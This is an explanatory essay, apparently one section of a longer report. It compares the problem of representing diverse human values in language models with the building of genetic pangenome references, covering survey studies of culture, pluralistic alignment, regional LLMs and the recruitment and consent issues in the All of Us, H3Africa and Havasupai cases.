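Grouping people poorly can make cultural differences seem to disappear. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) examined Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies in 36 countries and reported little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures. Of the project's participants, 39% were in the United States, and it recruited people everywhere through universities or a website for paid tasks. It classified participants by where they took part, regardless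 of origin, and then divided the countries into two groups, placing Chile with Germany and Sweden but Uruguay in the other group. Better measures of culture made the differences only slightly larger, but simulations suggested that such a design had little power to detect them. Anyone who tests a language model on online volunteers from many countries could easily make the same mistakes.

The results also depend on which questions the survey asks. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the distances between countries hardly changed when they randomly dropped half the questions. The new distances from the United States correlated with the originals at 0.95, and those from China at 0.87. But this test can't show how the distances would change if the survey included questions that nobody thought to ask, and the researchers acknowledge that the choice of questions may be biased. They also found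 that distances from the United States predict many established psychological measures better than distances from China do. They suggest that this may be partly because Western researchers studied the traits that struck them as unusual. Researchers have no complete list of values to compare, whereas geneticists can sequence a whole genome and compare every position in it.

Translation can also change a question's meaning, even when each word has an equivalent. Someone who says that family is very important may be thinking of a spouse and two children, or of eighty relatives. Translation may explain some of the difference between India's regions, since people there speak many languages.

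The meaning can shift even within one language. Chadha, Kleinbaum and Wood (2023), in *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, studied 1,328 students at an American business school who rated themselves and their classmates on social and emotional skills. International students from countries culturally further from the United States got lower ratings from their classmates but gave themselves higher ones. People were probably using different standards, since speaking one's mind or avoiding eye contact can be polite in one place and rude in another. Prejudice could explain the classmates' lower ratings, but not the international students' higher ratings of themselves.

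### What would be the allele of a value?

A geneticist can tell whether two people have the same allele by comparing their DNA, but researchers studying values have to decide which answers count as the same. Muthukrishna and colleagues allowed at most four alleles per question, and another team could reasonably have grouped the answers differently. They also concede that an answer is strictly a phenotype, an observable trait such as height. Average height differs between populations partly because diets do, and answers about thrift or job security may differ partly because incomes do. Some of the gap between cultural and genetic F_ST may therefore come from comparing traits with genes.

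A rule that people teach in words, such as a ban on eating pork, seems a better candidate for a gene-like unit, because it has a clear alternative and can pass from one person to another almost unchanged. But much of what a chatbot needs to give good advice is less definite. A father may believe that children should obey and also that they should think for themselves, and weigh the two differently depending on the child. Nobody has found a unit for that kind of judgement, and a list of the rules he accepts would leave it out.

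### How values spread and change

People inherit their genes from their parents and keep nearly the same sequence for life, so a DNA sample from 1990 is still a good record of its donor's genome. They get values from their parents too, but also from friends, teachers, preachers and strangers online, and they may change those values as adults. An essay from 1990 may therefore no longer match its author's opinions.

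This difference helps explain why values vary more between populations than genes do. Handley and Mathew point out that migration steadily erodes genetic differences, whereas migrants may adopt the customs of their new home. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 80% in one village and 40% in another of the same size, and one person in ten moves from each village to the other every generation. The gap shrinks by a fifth each generation, so after five generations it is about 13 points and F_ST has fallen from 0.17 to 0.02. If the villages differed by the same amount in a belief instead, and newcomers adopted local beliefs in the local proportions, the gap would still be 40 points.

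Social pressure also keeps groups distinct. Among the Turkana of Kenya, men beat and fine warriors of their own age group who show cowardice on a cattle raid. A young man who privately dislikes raiding has a good reason to conform, so people are more likely to follow a norm that is already common. Such a norm can last a long time and then change quickly once enough people stop enforcing it.

Unlike genes, norms can also change when people discuss them. Members of the Rendille, a small and militarily weak group, were more willing to cooperate with the stronger Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they shared more norms with the other clan. Handley and Mathew suggest that the elders may have decided, after discussion, that good relations with the Samburu were worth having.

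Survey data from 1981 to 2022 show that countries' values moved apart overall, even as contact between countries grew, and that they diverged most on tolerance and self-expression. A model trained on decades of text may therefore represent past values better than present ones, and may be more out of date for some countries than for others.

### When models change what people write

A language model can influence the people whose writing it learned from, whereas publishing a reference genome doesn't change anyone's DNA. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues argue that technologies that transmit ideas more faithfully, from the printing press to social media, support innovation but can also reduce diversity and make the world more WEIRD. Writing assistants may have a similar effect because they offer the same model's phrases to people in many countries.

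*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English, three about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words whenever they paused. The others wrote without help.

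The model's most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, although nobody had prompted it to favour Western answers. Its suggestions did adapt when the text already mentioned something Indian. Indians relied more on the suggestions, which supplied 53% of the characters in their essays, compared with 42% for Americans. They also altered suggestions in slightly more of their essays (63.5% against 59.4%). The suggestions cut the average time per essay by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that could easily be chance. But each accepted suggestion sped Indians up less than Americans.

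The team compared the essays by converting each one into a list of numbers representing its content and measuring how similar the lists were. They also read the essays for cultural references. With the model's help, Indians wrote more like Americans, both in what they chose to write about and how they described it. Some described Indian food and festivals as a Western visitor might.

Because participants were assigned at random, the suggestions probably caused the change. But some convergence was almost inevitable when one model supplied about half the text. The experiment is also better evidence about writing than about values, since someone who accepts a suggestion about pizza may still prefer biryani. The Indian participants were mostly graduates who did paid tasks online, and people less familiar with American culture might have accepted less of the suggested text or rewritten more of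 it.

There is some evidence that opinions can move as well. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted towards its views.

Writing that a model has influenced could pass the model's lean on to later models, as synthetic training text could. It could also hide the lean. Suppose 70% of a country's writers favour one side of an issue, and a model takes that side 90% of the time. If the model then supplies half of what people publish, 80% of new writing will favour that side. The gap between the model and new writing shrinks from 20 points to 10, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer who looked only at the new writing might conclude that the model had always been fairly representative. A survey of what people believe would reveal the error, unless the model had changed their beliefs too.

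## Could a pangenome approach be used for values?

A pangenome approach could help AI developers collect a wider range of values, but it wouldn't help them decide which ones a chatbot should express when it answers someone. Geneticists now have references built from hundreds of genomes, and developers could select survey respondents with few changes to the methods geneticists use to decide whose genomes to add. Those methods don't help with choosing between values, because geneticists can include different alleles in a reference without recommending one over another.

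### How a pangenome graph works

A pangenome usually takes the form of a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Salehi Nowbandegani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and cataloging variants in pangenome graphs*, describe each node as a stretch of DNA and each genome as a walk from node to node. Here are three invented haplotypes, with spaces between the nodes:

haplotype 1: GATT A CAG GCT

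haplotype 2: GATT C CAG GCT

haplotype 3: GATT C CAG AAATA GCT

All three haplotypes contain GATT, CAG and GCT, so the graph stores each of these once. After GATT, the graph splits into a node for A and a node for C, and both lead to CAG. From CAG, one link goes straight to GCT and another goes through AAATA, an insertion that only the third haplotype has.

Suppose haplotype 1 is the reference and a sequencing machine produces the read TTCCAGAAATA from someone with haplotype 3. The read differs from the reference by one changed letter and five extra ones, so alignment software might well reject it. With the graph, the software can follow the walk through C, CAG and AAATA, which the read matches perfectly. Reads from people with haplotype 1 align as well as before, because they still match the walk through A.

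The graph also permits a walk through A and then AAATA, a combination none of the three people has. Pangenomes therefore record which walks came from real genomes.

The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium published its first draft in 2023, with both haplotypes of 47 people from around the world. Liao, Asri and colleagues (2023), in *A draft human pangenome reference*, report that it added 119 million letters to GRCh38. When they used it to analyse short reads, they made 34% fewer errors in finding small variants than with methods based on GRCh38, and detected 104% more structural variants per haplotype. The GRCh38 methods had therefore missed about half of the structural variants that short reads can reveal.

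### Choosing genomes for coverage

*HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the consortium's second release, which appeared in July 2026 and contains 460 haplotypes from 230 people. The team picked 171 of these people with an algorithm called MaxVar. An earlier project had already sequenced the candidates' DNA cheaply with short reads, so the team knew roughly which variants each person carried before paying for a much more thorough sequence.

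MaxVar is a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without planning ahead. It lists the common variants among the candidates, removes those already in the reference, and picks the candidate who carries the most remaining variants. It then updates the list and repeats. A variant counts as covered once one person in the reference carries it.

To test the result, Lucas and colleagues used data from about 440,000 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. The data contained 7.27 million small variants with a frequency of at least 1%. The first pangenome release covered 91.9% of these variants and the second covers 99.4%, which reduces the number missing from about 588,000 to 41,000. The team expects to need 932 haplotypes to reach 99.9%.

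Coverage of rarer variants is lower. With the threshold at 0.1% instead of 1%, coverage rose from 62% to 83%. These figures include the common variants, so coverage of the rarer ones alone must be lower still. The earlier calculation of the chance of finding a harmless variant among a study's controls also explains this result. A random sample of 460 haplotypes has a 99% chance of including a variant with a frequency of 1%, but only a 37% chance of including one with a frequency of 0.1%. Raising the second figure to 99% would take about 4,600 haplotypes, or 2,300 people. Lucas and colleagues likewise estimate that covering 99% of variants down to that frequency would take thousands of people.

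These percentages describe variants found in Americans. Lucas and colleagues warn that neither All of Us nor the project that supplied most of the genomes represents Oceania or East, Central and Southern Africa well. A variant common in Papua New Guinea could be missing from the pangenome without lowering the measured coverage.

Coverage also differs from frequency. An allele counts as covered whether one of the 460 haplotypes has it or 400 do. Because MaxVar favours people with variants that the reference lacks, counting haplotypes in the pangenome is a poor way to estimate how common an allele is. This does no harm for aligning reads.

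### What more local genomes add

In *An Icelandic pangenome reference*, Holley, Eggertsson and colleagues (2026) added 698 haplotypes from 361 Icelanders to the consortium's first draft, which roughly doubled its number of small variants. They then realigned short reads from 57,630 Icelanders and found 98.96 million variants, 6.17% more than with a single reference genome.

That increase doesn't show how much the Icelandic haplotypes contributed, because the team also switched to new alignment software and to a pangenome that already included people from elsewhere. On a standard test genome from outside Iceland, the new software scored 83.28% for accuracy in difficult regions with the Icelandic haplotypes and 83.26% without them. Adding the haplotypes evidently made little difference for that genome, but it may help more with Icelanders' genomes.

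The team's discoveries are a better argument for local depth. One was a harmful variant in the gene *GBA1* that is associated with early Parkinson's disease, and the association held up in data from 429,193 British and Irish people. Holley and colleagues credit such discoveries to including rare variants, which users of other alignment programs are advised to leave out. For one of those programs, the advice is to exclude any variant with a frequency below 10%, because every extra allele adds a place where a read might fit by accident. Adding variants that a person doesn't have can therefore make aligning her reads slower and less accurate.

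### Choosing people by their survey answers

MaxVar requires cheap data on many people and a more expensive way to study a few of them. For values, the World Values Survey could provide the cheap data. Developers could use its answers to decide what kinds of people to interview at length or hire as raters. The table shows five invented respondents.

| Respondent | Where should a widowed mother live? | Who should choose a spouse? | May a doctor hide a fatal diagnosis? | Should you lend to a cousin who won't repay? |
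|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Her own home | The couple | No | No |
| Ben | Her own home | The couple | No | Yes |
| Clara | With a child | The couple | Yes | Yes |
| David | With a child | The couple and their parents | Yes | Yes |
| Emma | With a child | The parents | No | Yes |

The respondents hold nine different positions. If Anna is already in the collection, it covers four of them. Ben would add one more, Clara and Emma three each, and David four, so the algorithm picks David and coverage rises to eight. Only Emma holds the ninth position, that parents should choose, so the algorithm picks her next. Anna, David and Emma together cover all nine positions, whereas Anna, Ben and Clara would have covered only seven.

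Random answers to a survey would mislead the method more than sequencing errors do. On a long questionnaire, someone who ticked boxes at random would appear to hold more unusual positions than almost anyone else, so the algorithm would pick her early. Sequencing errors rarely cause this problem because MaxVar counts only variants that many people share, and a random error seldom reproduces one of those, whereas a random tick always lands on a real answer. Researchers would have to question people twice, or check that they were paying attention, before trusting the selection.

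A frequency threshold is also harder to justify for values. Botswana's 2.5 million people are about 0.03% of humanity, so a position held by all of them and nobody else would fall below even a global threshold of 0.1%. Setting a threshold for each country would solve that problem, but a minority spread thinly across many countries could still fall below the threshold in every one.

The chosen group would also misrepresent how common each view is. Suppose that 90% of the population thinks the couple should choose, 8% thinks the couple and parents should choose together, and 2% would leave it to the parents. Anna, David and Emma each hold a different one of these positions. If a model were trained equally on their answers, the rarest view would make up a third of those answers, about 17 times its share of the population. Greedy selection can find views that a dataset lacks, but developers would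 still need a random survey to find out how many people hold them.

### Three things a model could do with many values

A developer who has collected a broad range of views has to decide how the model should use them. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, which happen to match three features of a pangenome. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on pluralism and related areas, of which 29 stated both which form of pluralism they aimed for and whose views they compared the model with. Some of the 29 appear more than once in the table because they covered several forms or populations.

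| Form | What the model does when a widow asks whether to move in with her son | Counterpart in genetics | Entries in Wu and Bodhwani's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out every reasonable answer | Coverage | 4 |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone has specified | One walk through the graph | 16 |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Allele frequency | 18 |

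The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They suggest finding these answers by surveying people, grouping similar responses, and polling to see which groups of answers have enough support. The main danger is false balance, in which a model presents a fringe view as if it had as much support as the others. Stating how much support each answer has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues note that models were poor at this.

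Overton pluralism is the least studied of the three. More recent work includes a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) and a training method, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). All four entries in Wu and Bodhwani's review concern a population as a whole. None tests whether a model covers the reasonable views within a subgroup, such as elderly women, so a model could pass every test while omitting an answer that many widows would give.

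Steerable pluralism suits a user who wants advice from, say, a Catholic point of view. But a model that changes its answer when someone mentions Catholicism may be giving a stereotype that exaggerates what Catholics think. Checking this requires a record of real people's answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 101 questions from the World Values Survey to test whether naming a country moves four recent models towards the answers people there gave. The test includes three Arabic-speaking and three Spanish-speaking countries, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a country from that of its language.

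Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be an odd way to give advice. If 60% of people think the widow should move and 40% think she shouldn't, the model would tell six widows in ten to move, whatever their circumstances. Someone must also choose the population to match, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which population that would be for a product like ChatGPT, which has users everywhere. They present early evidence that standard post-training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, which fits the later finding that training tends to amplify majorities.

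A model can match a population's overall preferences exactly and still have large errors for the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer the same option. A model that reversed these figures would still get the overall figure of 50% right, but it would be off by 60 percentage points for each group.

### When all the candidate answers are alike

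Each of these forms needs data on how people's preferences differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) argues that most preference datasets can't capture these differences because the answers that raters compare are too similar. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, every candidate reply may be secular, even though some raters would prefer one that draws on their faith.

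The team, most of whom work at Meta, began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one struck a balance.

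Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In every country, the average person was near the middle on both dimensions, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values.

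Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same requests freely, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which values each answer expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of people's scores were within the models' range. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

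The survey may overstate the distance between people and models. Participants chose among answers that researchers had designed to differ, whereas the models could write any answer. The main analysis also left out every case in which a participant preferred Llama's default answer, the kind a model normally writes. But the spread of views among people and the similarity among models don't depend on comparing the two groups.

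That similarity directly affects preference data, because developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one favouring survival values 30% of the time. More randomness didn't reliably help, since a model can word the same advice in many ways.

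If the four answers are independent, a figure of 15% means each has about a 4% chance of being traditional. A developer would then need about 23 candidates for a 60% chance of including a traditional one, far more than a rater could sensibly compare. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with only four by asking a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" at once, which also raised coverage of survival values to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. MaxVar works similarly, since a person is less likely to be selected once the reference contains someone like her.

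To test whether varied candidates improve training, the team took requests from PRISM, the preference dataset with participants in 75 countries, and prepared three sets of candidates. The first came from repeated runs of Llama, the second consisted of PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third came from Llama with the new instruction. The team used four methods to try to teach two Llama models each of the four values in turn. With the first two sets, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. With the third set, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time, so candidates from one model with the new instruction were more useful for training than answers from 21 models without it.

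GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in this experiment and also graded the trained models. The results show that a consistent preference is easier to learn from varied candidates. Real raters are less consistent, so varying the candidates would probably help less if they chose the answers.

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with real raters in the same five countries. The table compares it with PRISM.

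| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) number of conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per request | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

Raters chose among four candidate responses at each turn of a conversation and explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. Having ten or more people judge the same request is especially useful because it shows where they disagree, whereas HelpSteer3 dropped the ratings that disagreed most.

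The dataset is broader than its predecessors in some ways and narrower in others. None of its countries is in Africa or East Asia. The team balanced part of it by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education, which seems to affect how Western a person's values are. MaxVar finds variants in real people, but a model still wrote the candidate responses here, so negatively correlated sampling can only bring out views the model has already learned. The model's traditional answer to a grieving widow may be an outsider's idea of what a religious person would want to hear. Developers could avoid this by having people from each community write some of the responses.

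### Where the comparison breaks down

A pangenome can include a harmful allele without harming anyone. Lucas and colleagues found seven haplotypes in their pangenome that may carry a risk of congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder. More complete examples of that region, including harmful forms, make the condition easier to diagnose. But if a chatbot presents a cruel opinion as one of several reasonable answers, it gives that opinion some support. Measuring coverage can't settle which views deserve that support, because that is a moral question.

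A graph can also keep both A and C at the same position indefinitely, but a model often has to choose. An AI assistant that manages a family's money has to decide whether to lend to a cousin. Even a chatbot that gives several answers has to put one first and decide how much to write about each, and a user in a hurry may read only the opening lines.

The pangenome is therefore a better guide to what a model should learn than to what it should recommend. A model that has learned why some families expect a widow to move in with her son can understand a user who takes this for granted, much as a pangenome graph lets an unusual read align. Current models may already have learned much of this. Zhang and colleagues stress that the models they tested gave a narrow range of answers by default but could write traditional ones when asked for variety.

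Another obstacle is that a graph needs shared coordinates. In the toy example, we know that A and C are alternatives because both come between GATT and CAG. Alignment works because any two human genomes are nearly identical, so a difference almost always has matching sequence on either side.

Even for DNA, the coordinates are partly a matter of choice. Salehi Nowbandegani and colleagues found that 3.5 million of the 29.6 million variants in the first draft pangenome, or 11.7%, are differences from a sequence that the old reference, GRCh38, doesn't contain. A changed letter inside an insertion, for example, has no position on GRCh38. To define variants like these, they picked a branching set of links that reaches every node, treated it as the reference, and counted every other link as a variant. A different set of links would give a different list of variants, though either list would describe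 the genomes completely. The team kept GRCh38 as the main branch so that existing software could use the results.

The method fails where genomes differ too much. Centromeres, the regions that help chromosomes separate when a cell divides, vary so much that the consortium's main graphs leave out most of their non-reference sequence. Lucas and colleagues could match only 42.5% of haplotypes to another in the collection whose centromere sequence differed by less than 20%.

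Values probably resemble centromeres more than the rest of the genome. A questionnaire provides coordinates by asking everyone the same questions, but only for the subjects it covers. Two men might both say that a son should take in his widowed mother, one because the son owes it to her for raising him and the other because she would be lonely by herself. A survey would record the same position for both, yet they might disagree about whether a son should take in a mother who abandoned him when he was a child. Software could group people's reasons by how similar their wording is, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest doing for answers, but whoever set it up would decide which differences mattered.

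### One broad model or many regional ones?

If one model can't serve everyone well, each region could have its own. Companies and public institutions in India, South Korea, Thailand, Sweden and elsewhere have built models for local users, often promising that they will understand the local culture. It is also clearer whose views a regional model should match. But most of the evidence so far is discouraging.

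In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues compared six models built for India with six global ones. They used each model's answers to ten World Values Survey questions to place it on Inglehart and Welzel's two-dimensional map of values. When they asked the questions in English without naming a country, all six Indian models were further from India on the map than the United States is, so an average American would have been a better guide to Indian values than any of these models.

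The team also used 94 questions from Pew surveys on which Indian and American opinion differed, and measured which country each model resembled more:

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

A model that answered exactly like Americans would score −1, and one that answered exactly like Indians would score 1. None of the models leaned clearly towards India. Three of the six Indian models leaned towards the United States, including the strongest, Sarvam-M, at about −0.22. The other three were close to zero.

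The differences can be large. For example, 53% of Indians called military rule a somewhat or very good way to govern their country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave a 98% probability to "very bad", the answer chosen by 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians. Its answer was closer to American than to Indian opinion, but much more one-sided than either. Many people would prefer the model's answer to the Indian majority's, which is a reason not to treat its tilt toward American opinion as a simple measure of quality.

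Naming India in the prompt moved the global models about 20% closer to India on the map, but moved the Indian models only 6% closer. Under some prompts, Sarvam-M got closer to India than the United States is. But Mistral 3.1, the French model it was based on, was closer still, so the Indian training doesn't explain this result.

Training on Indian text didn't reliably add knowledge of Indian customs either. The table gives the share of correct answers to 46 multiple-choice questions about India, before and after developers adapted a global model.

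| Global model | Indian model based on it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

Holley and colleagues could add Icelandic haplotypes to the consortium's pangenome graph without deleting anyone else's, although the extra variants can make alignment harder. By contrast, further training of a language model changes the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned, so new material can displace old.

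Results from other countries are similar, with one exception. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions in six languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. GPT-4o got 88% of the Korean questions right, compared with 72% for HyperClovaX, a South Korean model. GPT-4o also beat a Thai model on Thai questions and a Nordic model on Norwegian ones, by wide margins. But Alibaba's Qwen2 came first on the Chinese questions, with 85% to GPT-4o's 82%. The Thai and Nordic models had only 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2 had 72 billion, so size and resources may explain part of this pattern.

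However, knowing about a country isn't the same as sharing its values. Haslett and colleagues tested ten Chinese models, including a later Qwen model, and all of them answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

Most of the Indian models in the table are adaptations of foreign ones, so they don't show what a model trained from scratch on local text would do. The limited evidence on this isn't encouraging. Chae and colleagues cite research by Naous and colleagues, who found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic. This may be because Arabic websites carry much translated news and many articles about Western films and celebrities. Agarwal and colleagues blame the shortage of text grounded in local culture, especially text for pretraining. Regional developers face that shortage as much as global ones do.

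For now, a broad model with much more local data in its pretraining seems to be the better choice, and it is closer to what Holley and colleagues did for Iceland. The case for regional models is stronger on other grounds, such as support for neglected languages and local control over what a model may say. Even with a successful regional model, the problem of pluralism would recur on a smaller scale, because people in the same country disagree too. For example, a model that perfectly matched average Indian values would still suit some Indians much better than others.

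## What would recruiting underrepresented people achieve, and on whose terms?

A broadly representative language model needs data from people whom developers have mostly left out. Geneticists have been recruiting such people for more than a decade, and their largest project has led to findings that researchers would probably have missed with a European sample. But some communities now refuse to take part in genetic research because earlier researchers used DNA in ways the donors hadn't agreed to. AI developers could face the same distrust, and some already avoid recruitment by having models generate the preferences that missing people might hold.

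### All of Us

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened its All of Us programme to the whole country in 2018, aiming to enrol at least a million people. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. People join through a participating health care provider or sign up directly. The programme asks them to fill in surveys, share their medical records, have their height, weight and blood pressure measured, and give blood or saliva and urine. They can choose to receive results about their ancestry, disease risks and likely reactions to drugs.

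In June 2026 the programme released data from more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 medical records. According to the NIH (2026), this is the world's largest database combining the two. Registered researchers can use it for free.

The NIH also reports that 86% of participants come from communities that medical research has historically underrepresented, but this figure covers much more than ancestry. The All of Us Research Program's *How does All of Us assess diversity?* counts anyone who is not white, is 65 or older, has a low income, didn't finish high school, lives in a rural area, has a disability, belongs to a sexual or gender minority, or has poor access to health care. A white retired surgeon would therefore be included at age 70. The NIH's announcement also mentions women, but the programme's list doesn't, so it is unclear whether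 being a woman was enough to be counted in the 86%.

Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues report in *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report* that 56% of participants described themselves as white. Even if everyone else counts as underrepresented, they make up only 44 points of the 86% who do. The other 42 points must be white people who qualify for another reason, and they are about three-quarters of all the white participants.

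For genetics, the ancestry of the people whose genomes were sequenced matters more. Of these people, 52.4% identified as white, 16.5% as Black and 3.4% as Asian. They are far more varied than the participants in most genome-wide association studies, around 90% of whom are European, but the share of Asians is still smaller than in the American population. Tang and colleagues warn against assuming that the participants represent the country. For example, 62.6% are female, and 22.6% have an advanced degree, compared with about one in seven American adults.

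### What the diversity has contributed

An earlier release of 245,388 genomes contained more than 275 million previously unreported variants, nearly all of them rare. Bick and colleagues found only 454 protein-altering variants that were common in at least one non-European group and rare among people of European ancestry. A long list of new variants is therefore weak evidence of medical progress, and it is better to look at what researchers have done with the data.

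One good example is creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors use its level to estimate how well the kidneys work. People of African ancestry have higher levels on average, even when their kidneys work equally well, and nobody knew why. American doctors adjusted for this with a formula that included whether the patient was Black, until a medical task force recommended dropping race from it in 2021.

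In *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025) looked for a genetic explanation in 18,979 All of Us participants who had both African and European ancestry and no recorded chronic kidney disease. The strongest result was a variant next to *GATM*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make creatine, which the body turns into creatinine. The variant's frequency is 41% among people of African ancestry and 0.1% among Europeans. A sample of this size would contain about 15,700 copies of the variant at the African-ancestry frequency and 38 at the European frequency.

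A score made from ten variants accounted for the whole association between African ancestry and creatinine. This result is less conclusive than it seems because the team favoured variants that are much more common in people of African ancestry, which makes the score partly a measure of ancestry itself, and because they tested the score on the same people they had used to build it. The evidence about *GATM* is stronger because three different methods pointed to the same region.

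A diverse dataset can also be more useful than a larger, less diverse one. *All of Us diversity and scale improve polygenic prediction contextually* describes scores for 32 traits and diseases, built from All of Us, UK Biobank or both. For some traits, particularly in people of African ancestry, scores built from All of Us alone predicted better than those built from both databases. The All of Us score for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, explained 5.5% of the variation, compared with 3.5% for the combined score. A variant common in people of African ancestry strongly affects this trait, and adding hundreds of thousands of Europeans probably diluted its effect.

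Some accounts give All of Us too much credit. The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world’s largest genomics-and-health database* (2026) says that the programme helped uncover variants that protect people of African ancestry from kidney disease. But *Precision Diagnosis in APOL1 Kidney Disease With the p.N264K M1 Protective Variant* (Martinelli, Ke and colleagues, 2026) draws its main evidence for one such variant from patients at two American hospital systems. The team used All of Us as one of three databases to check the finding. All three showed an effect in the same direction, but the result of this check was not statistically significant.

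### Budget cuts

All of Us had a budget of $541 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Friends of All of Us Research Program's *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026), a letter to Congress from universities, companies and medical groups. By 2026 its budget had fallen by 72%. The All of Us Research Program's *Funding and Research Partnerships* projects $122 million for 2027, nearly 80% less than in 2023, because a ten-year fund created by Congress has ended. Other parts of the NIH and two federal agencies contributed about $106 million in 2026, but that money was for studies that serve the funders' own priorities.

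The programme has reduced enrolment, collected less data and delayed its plans to include more children. It has enrolled about 888,000 people, and its head, Joshua Denny, told Bodemeier Loayza Careaga in *The NIH's All of Us Database Expands into Multiomics* that it would have passed a million without the cuts. The cuts could also make future recruits less varied, because reaching people who have no regular doctor probably costs more than waiting for volunteers.

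### Research led from Africa

H3Africa (Human Heredity and Health in Africa) also relied on the NIH for money, along with Britain's Wellcome Trust, but African scientists led the research. Ojewunmi and Fatumo report that it studied about 118,000 people in 51 projects across 30 African countries between 2012 and 2022. The consortium built stores for biological samples and trained researchers to analyse the data. With the company Illumina, it also designed a chip that tests about 2.3 million variants chosen using African genomes. Testing people with the chip is much cheaper than sequencing their genomes.

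Local leadership changes who decides what to study and who gets to publish. H3Africa's rules gave the scientists who collected the data time to publish before outsiders could. African researchers have also pursued diseases that matter more in their own countries. About 270,000 of the 300,000 babies born with sickle cell disease each year are born in sub-Saharan Africa, yet Ojewunmi and Fatumo found only two genome-wide association studies of the disease done on the continent.

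Fatumo and colleagues also report that some Africans are reluctant to take part because researchers have exploited people's genomic data in the past. They credit H3Africa and a long-running Ugandan study with rebuilding trust by involving communities. Fatumo has worked on the Ugandan study, so this is partly an insider's view. Although H3Africa was led locally, it still needed foreign funders.

### The Havasupai case

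The best-known case of such distrust in the United States involves the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon. Many of them had diabetes, and in 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began collecting blood to look for a genetic cause. More than 200 people gave samples. The consent form mentioned research on the causes of behavioural and medical disorders, but the donors understood the study to be about diabetes.

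Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of people into the Americas. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this in 2003 when she attended a student's presentation at the university. The migration research was especially upsetting because the Havasupai believe their people originated in the canyon, and their claim to the land is connected with that belief.

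The tribe banned the university's researchers from its reservation and sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the consent form's broad wording had been enough.

The later studies mainly harmed the tribe's reputation and its account of its own history, and did no physical harm to the donors. The damage also affected members who had never given blood. Ordinary consent forms don't cover harm to a group, because each person agrees only to risks to himself or herself.

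### The Human Genome Diversity Project

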